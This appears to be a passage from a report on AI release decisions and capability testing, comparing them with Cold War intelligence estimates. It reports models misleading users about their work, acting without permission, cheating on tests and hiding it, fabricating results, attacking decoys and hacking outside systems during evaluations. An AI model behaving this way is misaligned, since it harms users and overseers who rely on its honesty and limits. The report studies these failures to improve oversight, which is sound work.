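GPT‑6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer cancelling a planned release because of its own tests. OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The model wrote better than GPT‑6 Astra and handled complex jobs alone, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without checking with them, and used outside tools when this could be risky.

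On September 28, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT‑6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT‑6.1 had improved at persisting with difficult tasks but fell short on staying within its permissions.

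OpenAI did not say how often the model misbehaved or what rate would have been acceptable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported halting the rollout but noted that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Publicity may have influenced OpenAI, since a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

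Still, the restriction did little harm to users, who kept GPT‑6 Astra and missed only the improvements. OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later ones, and by December 1 AISI had tested a successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra. The successor may not have fixed the problem. Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault.

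On September 30, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google limited its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted cybersecurity experts. The company said it wanted to prevent misuse by hackers and release such abilities in phases, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed patients' personal information and that other advanced models had missed. This supports giving defenders the model first, but it also means that the defenders Google excluded lost a useful tool.

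In October, Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a long safety report that covers outside testing, the severity of jailbreaks and the model's awareness of tests. Google then kept releasing models, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. An outsider judging the September restriction would want to know how much better Argon was at attacks than GPT‑6 Astra, which had been on general release for four weeks.

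Anthropic announced the latest restriction on November 30. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. These numbers reflect effort, but they don't measure how much misuse the filters miss now or may miss when releases resume.

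Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the training delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing in October. It also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay occurred, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

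Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Holding back Mythos for several months is better evidence of this than the new pause, which was only days old in early December and came after a major product launch.

### Releases that may have been too permissive

Evaluators had a warning about GPT‑5.6 Sol before its public release. METR recorded the high rate of cheating described earlier, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that the model then tried to hide it. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, as quoted by R&D World.

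METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, and argued that this was a good sign about its ability to catch worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a result from Apollo Research that complicates this reading. Sol mentioned much less often than GPT‑5.5 that it was being tested, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it noticed less often.

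The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed after Sol's public release, began during an ExploitGym run. OpenAI then built a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, adding decoys that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its production safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs. Astra never did, but that result is harder to trust because Astra often recognizes when it is being tested.

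The tests before Sol's release therefore showed that Sol tended to cheat, but didn't measure whether it would also attack outside systems. The decoy test could have measured this, but OpenAI built it only after the accident. However, the accident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to release Sol to the public. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the public version had better safeguards than the one in OpenAI's laboratory.

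Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four disclosures in two months.

| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | What happened during testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Models broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and an unknown flaw |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Claude hacked three organisations; staff discovered this in a review of 141,000 test runs |
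| Meta | August 5 | A configuration error by Irregular, an outside tester, gave the Muse model internet access, and it hacked a company |
| Google | September 18 | Gemini had hacked three companies in May by guessing a password or finding credentials in public code |

Withholding these models from the public would not have prevented any of the four incidents. The developers had underestimated the risk of running the tests, and at least some of them had isolated the models poorly. These are the strongest examples of under-restriction in 2026, but they concern how developers used the models internally, before deciding whether to release them.

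Misuse by customers is more relevant to release decisions. The Indian Express article *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September report on attacks that used Claude. One operation linked to China hit about 50 organisations, and another group targeted 42 in Europe and breached 14. Anthropic had made these models available relying on safeguards to prevent such attacks, and the safeguards failed at least some of the time.

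Tests of how well a model attacks on its own could easily have missed part of this danger. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed the model at every step. A model that fails to complete a simulated attack alone may still make a skilled attacker much faster. Yet the attacks don't show that Anthropic should have withheld the models, because the attackers might have done nearly as well with a rival company's models.

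Testing before release can't catch failures caused by later changes. In May 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on an unauthorised modification, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*.

### Why outcomes are a poor guide

If a developer restricts a model and no disaster follows, the public can't tell from that outcome alone whether the restriction prevented one or the model was harmless all along. The restriction was valuable in the first case and wasteful in the second.

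A year without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, even if the model was released without restrictions. Suppose observers think a warning about biological weapons has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, an unrestricted release has a 10% chance of leading to a visible attack within a year. After a year with no visible attack, the probability that the warning was right falls only to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%. If a restriction halves the chance of an attack, the probability falls only to about 49%.

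Outcomes can test a warning about frequent harms, such as widespread cybercrime, within a reasonable time, but a warning about a single catastrophic attack may remain untested for decades. If a correct warning about hacking meant an 80% chance of a visible rise in break-ins within a year of free release, a year without such a rise would lower the probability that the warning was correct from 50% to about 17%.

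Judging a release by the harm that follows it can mean blaming it for harm it didn't cause. GPT‑6 Astra came out on September 3, the same month that the rise in AI-assisted attacks reported by the NCSC began. Some attackers may have bought access to Astra from resellers, but the attacks exploited old weaknesses that didn't require such a strong model.

A bad outcome can also follow a reasonable decision. With the 20% cut-off from the first section, a developer should release a model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it releases a hundred such models, about five will turn out to be dangerous, and critics will remember those five. If twenty turned out to be dangerous, the critics would have better grounds for complaint, because the developer would have been underestimating the risk.

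The best evidence about a restriction comes from someone else releasing an equally able model without it. The copy of GPT‑2 provided that evidence, so the judgement on GPT‑2 can be fairly firm. There is no equally good evidence for Mythos Preview. GPT‑5.6 Sol matched it on one test and reached the public three months later, but with safeguards. If no disasters followed that launch, it would suggest that such a model can be safe behind filters, which Anthropic had not doubted in April.

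A model as good as Mythos Preview whose weights anyone could download would be a closer comparison. If attacks with it remained rare for a year, the danger would look smaller than Anthropic feared, though defenders would by then have fixed many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. If attacks rose sharply, investigators would need to show that the attackers used the new model and could not have succeeded with an older one.

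Developers can also gather evidence without waiting for a rival. They can retest a withheld model with better methods, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, or check whether older models would have answered the requests that their filters blocked. Dated records of what the company knew when it decided are just as important. For GPT‑6.1 Astra, the misbehaviour rates from September would be better evidence of whether OpenAI was right to cancel the launch than anything a later model does.

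## How often have intelligence services overestimated threats, and what followed?

Governments have assessed dangerous capabilities for much longer than AI companies have. The United States has declassified many of its National Intelligence Estimates, which give its intelligence agencies' joint view and note where they disagree. Historians can compare these estimates with what the Soviet Union and Iraq actually had. In the most famous errors, the agencies exaggerated the threat, but they also missed dangerous programmes, and some estimates were too high on one weapon and too low on another.

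### The bomber gap

In July 1955, observers at an air display in Moscow counted what looked like at least 20 Bisons, a new Soviet heavy bomber. Because some of an air force's planes are always under repair, analysts reckoned that the Soviets could have up to 40 in total. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the same ten aircraft had apparently flown past more than once in different formations.

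US intelligence estimates from 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 that it used as refuelling tankers, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* by Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates at the CIA.

The display alone can't explain so large an error. The agencies had little evidence of what Soviet factories were producing, as they admitted in the foreword to their March 1956 estimate. They called the evidence incomplete and "sometimes even fragmentary" and said the estimate therefore also rested on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had to be able to strike American nuclear forces and that its missiles would not be ready for some years, so it would build long-range bombers in quantity. But Soviet leaders apparently never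 thought the Bison was good enough and put their effort into missiles, a possibility the agencies had also mentioned in the foreword.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on the risks of new technologies, writes in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the United States responded by building up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The bomber gap probably explains only part of this buildup, because the B-47, an American medium jet bomber, entered service in 1953, two years before the Moscow display.

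The U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Its photographs, along with closer study of the aircraft factories, brought the forecasts near the truth by 1958. The photographs also helped the White House turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers, but it couldn't make the photographs public without revealing the flights. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes the heavy criticism President Eisenhower took for playing down the threat.

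While the agencies overestimated the Soviet bombers that could reach America, they underestimated those that could reach Europe. They expected Soviet medium bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent shares one's priorities. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons, but Soviet planners also had to worry about the American and allied forces near their borders.

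### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies predicted in a special estimate that up to 500 Soviet ICBMs would be in service by mid-1961. In February 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. *National Intelligence Estimate*, the text of one of these estimates published by the Office of the Historian, records that every member of the intelligence board thought more than 200 unlikely.

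*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011, explains where the numbers came from. Analysts had good evidence that the Soviets were testing a large missile, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. They based the low end of the range on the output of one factory and the high end on two. But the SS-6 was hard to handle and couldn't hold its fuel for long, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile, which the Americans didn't know. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun, and CIA papers that year accepted this as fact.

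In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range, rated none of the others "probable" and called four "possible". The Air Force argued that the United States had missed the evidence, which was reasonable up to a point because the U-2 had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. But CIA analysts had asked American contractors what a large missile programme requires, and one analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that the Soviet programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers. The agencies had seen no sign of such an effort.

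How much an empty search should count depends on how likely it was to find something if it was there. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that a large force exists. If the search would find at least one site of such a force 90% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. The CIA and the Air Force were in effect disagreeing about how sensitive a test was, as a developer and its critics do when a model fails a capability evaluation.

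The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963, the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles, the director of the CIA favoured 400, and the Army and Navy chose 200. The actual number was 91. Parkinson and Potter observe that each service's dissents supported its short-term interests. The Air Force would operate most of the weapons needed to answer a large Soviet force. The Army and Navy, whose figure was the closest, competed with the Air Force for money and so stood to gain from a low estimate.

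By then the alarm had become a political issue. John F. Kennedy used it in his 1958 Senate campaign and in his run for president, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. When the CIA's director told senators in January 1960 that the Soviet programme was moving at a measured pace, they accused the administration of switching from estimates of what the Soviets could build to estimates of what they intended to build. The accusation was partly right, but the change was an improvement, because the older forecasts had treated the ability to build missiles as a plan to build them.

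The new evidence came from reconnaissance satellites, which returned their first usable pictures in August 1960, and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA and the British in 1961 that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 a new estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Analysts arrived at four only later. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), by Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a simpler account. It quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who recalled that the 1961 estimate itself had counted exactly four.

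The American build-up continued after the evidence that had helped to justify it proved wrong. The United States had about 40 ICBMs when it learned that the Soviets had a handful, and it went on to deploy 1,054. Belfield thinks the scare may have brought the weapons forward by about five years, but that is a guess, because the United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik.

### Team B

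In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts called Team B write a rival assessment of Soviet aims, using the same intelligence as the official estimators. Team B's members already thought the official estimates too complacent, and some of their supporters were organising a campaign against détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow.

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also overestimated the bomber's range and the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles, and predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It denied that the weak Soviet economy was holding back the military, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

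Team B had no conclusive evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, so it inferred their intentions from the forces they were building. It argued that these forces exceeded what deterrence required and that Moscow must therefore be preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Garthoff points out that the same argument would have implied this about the United States, which had more warheads. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without relying on sound, but it treated the absence as a worrying sign, so no search result could have reassured it.

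The panel's conclusions quickly leaked to the press, but Garthoff finds that they had little direct effect on the official estimates. The CIA also overestimated Soviet missile accuracy from 1977 to 1980, because some missile tests had gone better than expected. It concluded that American land-based missiles would soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack, and this fear became a major argument for more defence spending. Analysts revised the accuracy figures in 1983, and the next estimate postponed the predicted vulnerability by ten years.

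Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He was hardly neutral, since he had spent much of his career working for arms control, which Team B's supporters opposed. But the bomber count and the spending figures don't depend on his politics.

### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. It put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

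UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and American agencies had few sources of their own there. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the Americans could not question him directly before the war. He later admitted he had made the story up. Many reports seemed to support the claim, but several originated with him.

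The main physical evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was a set of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence office found the whole nuclear case unconvincing. The classified estimate included these objections. The public version left out many of the caveats and the names of the dissenting agencies, which made the agencies seem much surer than they were. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these omissions in its 2004 report.

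In Iraq, analysts started from a presumed plan instead of inferring one from a capability, as they had in the missile gap. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and probably wanted such weapons again, so analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that he had hidden them. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

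The estimate helped persuade Congress and the public, but it probably didn't cause the war by itself. The Bush administration was already making the case for action when senators asked for the estimate, which the agencies wrote in a few weeks. Its errors were corrected only after the war had started, and they led to reforms in how American agencies check their sources and handle dissent.

### Why caution can mislead the person who decides

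The three Cold War scares shared a source of error, which Garthoff describes as a preference for the most plausible worst case. Estimators thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than necessary. This caution makes sense when choosing a policy, but building it into an estimate causes problems if the policymaker then applies the same caution again.

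The cut-off in the first section's decision rule already accounts for the size of the possible harm. Suppose the cut-off is 20% and the evidence supports a probability of 10%. An analyst who reports 30% "to be safe" leads the developer to restrict a model it should release, without knowing that the estimate includes a safety margin. If three people each add a margin, one to the test result, one to the threat and one to the safeguards, their caution may affect the final figure more than the evidence about the model does.

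Overestimating a threat can also increase it, so it does not simply add a margin of safety. When a government buys weapons in response to an exaggerated threat, its rival can see them and may build more of its own. Garthoff criticises the estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed when American decisions could change them.

### The threats that intelligence services missed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. In July, the CIA had judged that mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. A CIA report on September 20 still gave the same dates, after American aircraft had collected debris from the explosion. The agency knew little about Soviet uranium supplies or the help that Soviet scientists had received from spies inside the American bomb project.

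Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon but badly underestimated its progress. The first target list for the air campaign contained two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than 20. Iraq had been enriching uranium by several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and analysts did not expect anyone to revive. After missing this programme, the agencies became more afraid of missing another, and the 2005 commission saw this as one reason for their error in 2002.

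The Soviet biological weapons programme may be the most serious threat that intelligence services missed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then built what Belfield calls the largest programme in history. Western governments suspected a violation, particularly after anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and some Western scientists believed them. The programme's scale became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

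Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake about the United States. They assumed it would also cheat on the treaty, although President Nixon had announced in 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons. According to Belfield, the Soviet programme was partly a response to that false belief, and the United States then underestimated the programme.

Intelligence services can also know about a weapon and misjudge what its owner will do with it. In 1962 the American agencies unanimously judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba, but it did. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes that the missiles were already known to exist, and the surprise was that Moscow was willing to send them. U-2 flights detected the missiles before all of them were ready, so monitoring partly made up for the mistaken forecast.

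### Wohlstetter's argument

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the belief, by then held by many Americans, that their government habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and that this drove the arms race. In two essays for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, he compared the Pentagon's published forecasts from the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* still defends a version of the belief, describing the United States as repeatedly trying to close gaps while Moscow was struggling to catch up.

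The secret estimates that Garthoff collected bear Wohlstetter out for that decade. The table combines them with the missile-gap figures.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 350 to 450 by mid-1963 | 91 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
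| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Satellites had made it possible to count existing launchers, and short-term forecasts were now quite accurate. Long-term forecasts still depended on a guess about Soviet aims. Most estimators had once assumed that Moscow wanted superiority, but they now assumed that it would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why they didn't expect the Soviets to want as many missiles as the United States, which was building more than 1,000 for its own deterrent.

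Wohlstetter's result depends on the years he covered. He would have found some of the largest overestimates on record if he had included the missile-gap years, and more overestimates if he had continued into the next decade. His evidence refutes the claim that American estimates were always too high, but it can't show that they were usually too low.

Earlier errors may also have caused later ones. Garthoff says that the low forecasts of the 1960s increased later alarm about Soviet missiles, and that alarm led to Team B. He also suspects that the CIA overestimated missile accuracy in the late 1970s partly because it had underestimated it before. Underestimating Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 contributed to overestimating them in 2002. An organisation has reason to correct its methods after a mistake, but it can easily overcorrect.

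### What happens when researchers count every forecast

A list of scandals can't show how often intelligence services are wrong, because it leaves out correct judgements and unnoticed errors. In an invented example, a service makes 1,000 judgements and gets 940 right. Of the 60 errors, 40 exaggerate a threat and 20 understate one. If inquiries expose a quarter of the exaggerations and a twentieth of the understatements, the public hears of ten exaggerations and one understatement. It would conclude that the service exaggerates ten times as often as it understates, when the true ratio is two to one, and it would not know that 94% of the judgements were correct.

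The known cases could overrepresent either overestimates or underestimates. An overestimate that leads to a war gets an official inquiry, while a hidden programme that nobody uses may never be discovered. But a surprise attack is impossible to overlook, and an exaggerated threat may be left out of the next report without comment.

The best-known attempt at a full count is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts came from two teams in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). A typical forecast, quoted in Policy Options, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

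Mandel and Barnes measured calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A good service needs both, because a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happen, can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

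Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, cite evidence that intelligence forecasts tend to be underconfident. For example, analysts might call an event 75% likely when such events happen more often than that. Agencies usually train analysts to beware of overconfidence, and the paper warns that this training may make the underconfidence worse and leave policymakers with vaguer advice. Someone who knew only the Iraq case would probably still recommend it.

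The Canadian result doesn't show that the four American failures were flukes. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), an earlier Canadian report, used 1,422 forecasts whose outcomes the researchers had information about. Anyone can check a forecast of war within six months once the six months have passed, but judgements about a hidden arsenal often can't be checked for decades. A study of this kind is therefore likely to leave out the questions on which the United States went most badly wrong.

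*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) also warns that these analysts may not be comparable with the experts who did poorly in earlier research. For example, a team that answers easier questions will look better. The scores also don't measure whether analysts exaggerate threats. A team could be well calibrated overall and still be too pessimistic about weapons, if its errors on other subjects offset that pessimism.

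Garthoff reports that in 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts of Soviet strategic weapons from 1974 to 1986. Of 17 new or modernised systems, the forecasts had expected ten to arrive earlier, or in larger numbers at first, than they did, and had underestimated only one. Even the lowest forecast for nuclear warheads was too high in every year from 1978 to 1985.

These mistakes were related. In 1982, CIA analysts realised that each programme's forecast looked reasonable by itself, but that the programmes together would have required a huge increase in Soviet spending. They couldn't tell which forecasts to cut, so the total stayed too high. By 1986 they had a method that used thousands of simulations to lower the total. The head of the CIA's Soviet analysis office asked to explain the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate, but the footnote was left out.

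Even this review covers only one kind of weapon in one country over 12 years. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't systematically track their accuracy, and so don't know how accurate they are or in which direction they tend to err. Nobody knows how often they overestimate threats. American estimates of Soviet strategic weapons, however, are known to have been too high in the late 1950s and again from the mid-1970s, and too low in between.

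### How far the comparison with AI holds

Belfield and Ruhl draw on the missile gap to argue that policymakers should check a rival's real progress in AI before joining a race against it. They argue that AI may be especially prone to false alarms because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who says a country could easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, also challenged the idea of an "AI arms race" in CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a discussion of how armed forces adopt AI.

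Belfield, Ruhl and Shanahan are all concerned with competition between countries. When a company is deciding whether to release a model, overestimating its rivals leads to too little restriction, the opposite of the effect of overestimating its own model. In the first section's example, restriction would prevent half of the possible harm and the cut-off was 20%. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to release an equally capable model might think restriction would prevent only a tenth of the harm. The cut-off would then rise fivefold, to 100%, and the developer would never restrict.

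Before Ruhl and Belfield wrote the article together, Ruhl commented on Belfield's longer essay that he suspected hindsight bias. When the American atomic bomb project began, its scientists had good reason to fear that Germany would get there first, and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. He thought they decided correctly even though Germany turned out to have no serious programme. Belfield agreed that the early decision was defensible, but stressed that almost nobody left when better information arrived in 1944. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned after learning that there was no German bomb to deter.

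Another reader objected that Belfield had built the lesson on two overestimates and mentioned the underestimates only in passing. Belfield accepted that the essay shows no overall pattern and called it a cautionary tale. *From benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories* draws on a missed warning instead, comparing AI with Pearl Harbor, where different American agencies each had part of the evidence and nobody combined it. Its argument that researchers already have scattered evidence of danger deserves attention, but the analogy can't show that this evidence, taken together, points to a real threat. Analysts can make almost any set of fragments look like a missed warning once they know what happened next.

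AI developers can test their own models directly, whereas American analysts in 1960 had to infer how many missiles the Soviet Union had from aerial photographs, radio signals and speeches. A developer can run its model thousands of times, change the conditions and give a copy to a sceptic. Many of the mistakes behind the missile gap would therefore be inexcusable in a developer's capability evaluation. But a developer can't test the people who might misuse the model, and it has no spies to report on them, so for that part of a risk assessment it is in much the same position as the analysts of 1960, or a worse one.

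An AI developer has no direct access to a rival's secret models. Carlos Perez, a security expert at the company TrustedSec, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has models it has not made public, so its gap with the United States may be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest. The same kind of uncertainty produced the missile gap. It matters most when a developer defends a release by pointing to what others are about to do.

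Direct test results also go out of date quickly. The Soviet missile force grew from 4 launchers to 38 between mid-1961 and mid-1962, but satellites could photograph new sites while workers were still building them. An AI model can become more capable without any visible construction when someone gives it better tools or a larger computing budget, and its successor may arrive within months. A test result that was accurate in the spring can therefore be an underestimate by the autumn. Bomber factories never changed that fast, so overestimates will probably be a smaller share of the problem for AI than the historical cases suggest.

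The last difference is who makes the assessment. The closest Cold War parallel to an AI developer is the US Air Force, which assessed the Soviet threat and also asked for the weapons to meet it. But the Air Force had to argue with agencies that had different interests and saw much of the same evidence. When it withheld a list of suspected missile sites in 1960, the intelligence board's missile committee demanded the list, and the working group then found no probable site outside the test range.

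A developer sells the product it assesses, and has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what the product can do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* describes risks in both overestimating and underestimating AI, and urges the Pentagon to hire its own technical evaluators to check vendors' claims. A government can insist on such checks when it buys AI, but for most releases the developer still decides how much outside evaluators see.

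## How can the measurements be made more reliable?

Most of the testing errors described so far have a known remedy, but some remedies work only if the evaluator applies them before seeing any results.

### Deciding in advance what would count

An evaluator should start by writing down which result would change the decision. Once people have seen a score, they can nearly always find a reason why it is or isn't high enough to matter. Ziosi and colleagues write that in ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk.

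*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability. It asks developers to publish the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability and to state whether they chose these scores before the test. In one example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger, so more testing is needed.

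*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they get access to the model. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments.

Setting the decision rule before the test takes almost no effort, but it can commit a developer to a bad threshold. Anthropic's fivefold uplift threshold, for instance, may have been impossible to reach. A developer can still change its rule after the test, but it then has to explain why.

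### Comparing the model with other models and with people

A score means little unless the evaluator has run the same test on models that people already have. Comparison with the developer's previous model shows how much has changed. Comparison with a rival's public model shows what customers could get elsewhere, and comparison with the best downloadable model shows what an attacker can use with no safeguards or monitoring.

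Comparisons between model generations need equal token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same tools and token budgets, with five runs per task under each set of conditions. A small budget hides some of the newer models' progress, as AISI's hacking tests showed, but giving a large budget only to the newest model exaggerates that progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend giving each generation the same budget and repeating the comparison across a wide range of budgets.

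Identical conditions can also be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The International Network advises evaluators to grade every model the same way but to let the prompts differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do.

A test's format can also affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested them on the harder version, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have been saturated.

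Comparing a model's scores with people's scores can change how the results look. Google left experts' scores out of its six chemistry and biology tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the experts' scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

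Experts' scores still don't show how much a model helps someone. Measuring that requires an uplift trial, which includes a group of people working without the model. Such trials are the slowest comparison to run. Rerunning an older model for comparison takes only computing time, provided its developer still offers it.

### Showing that more effort no longer helps

The evaluator next has to show that the score reflects the model's ability and not a lack of effort in eliciting it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

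Elicitation can overstate ability as well as understate it. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the tasks used for the final score may end up with prompts that work only on those tasks. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with 2 to 5 tasks, tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final result. In a test with 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the result the developer reports. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a larger test can hold back a larger share. An evaluator can't split a cyber range that consists of a single long task.

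The evaluator plots the model's score against the computing budget to find the point where more compute stops raising the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more compute would no longer let the model solve harder tasks.

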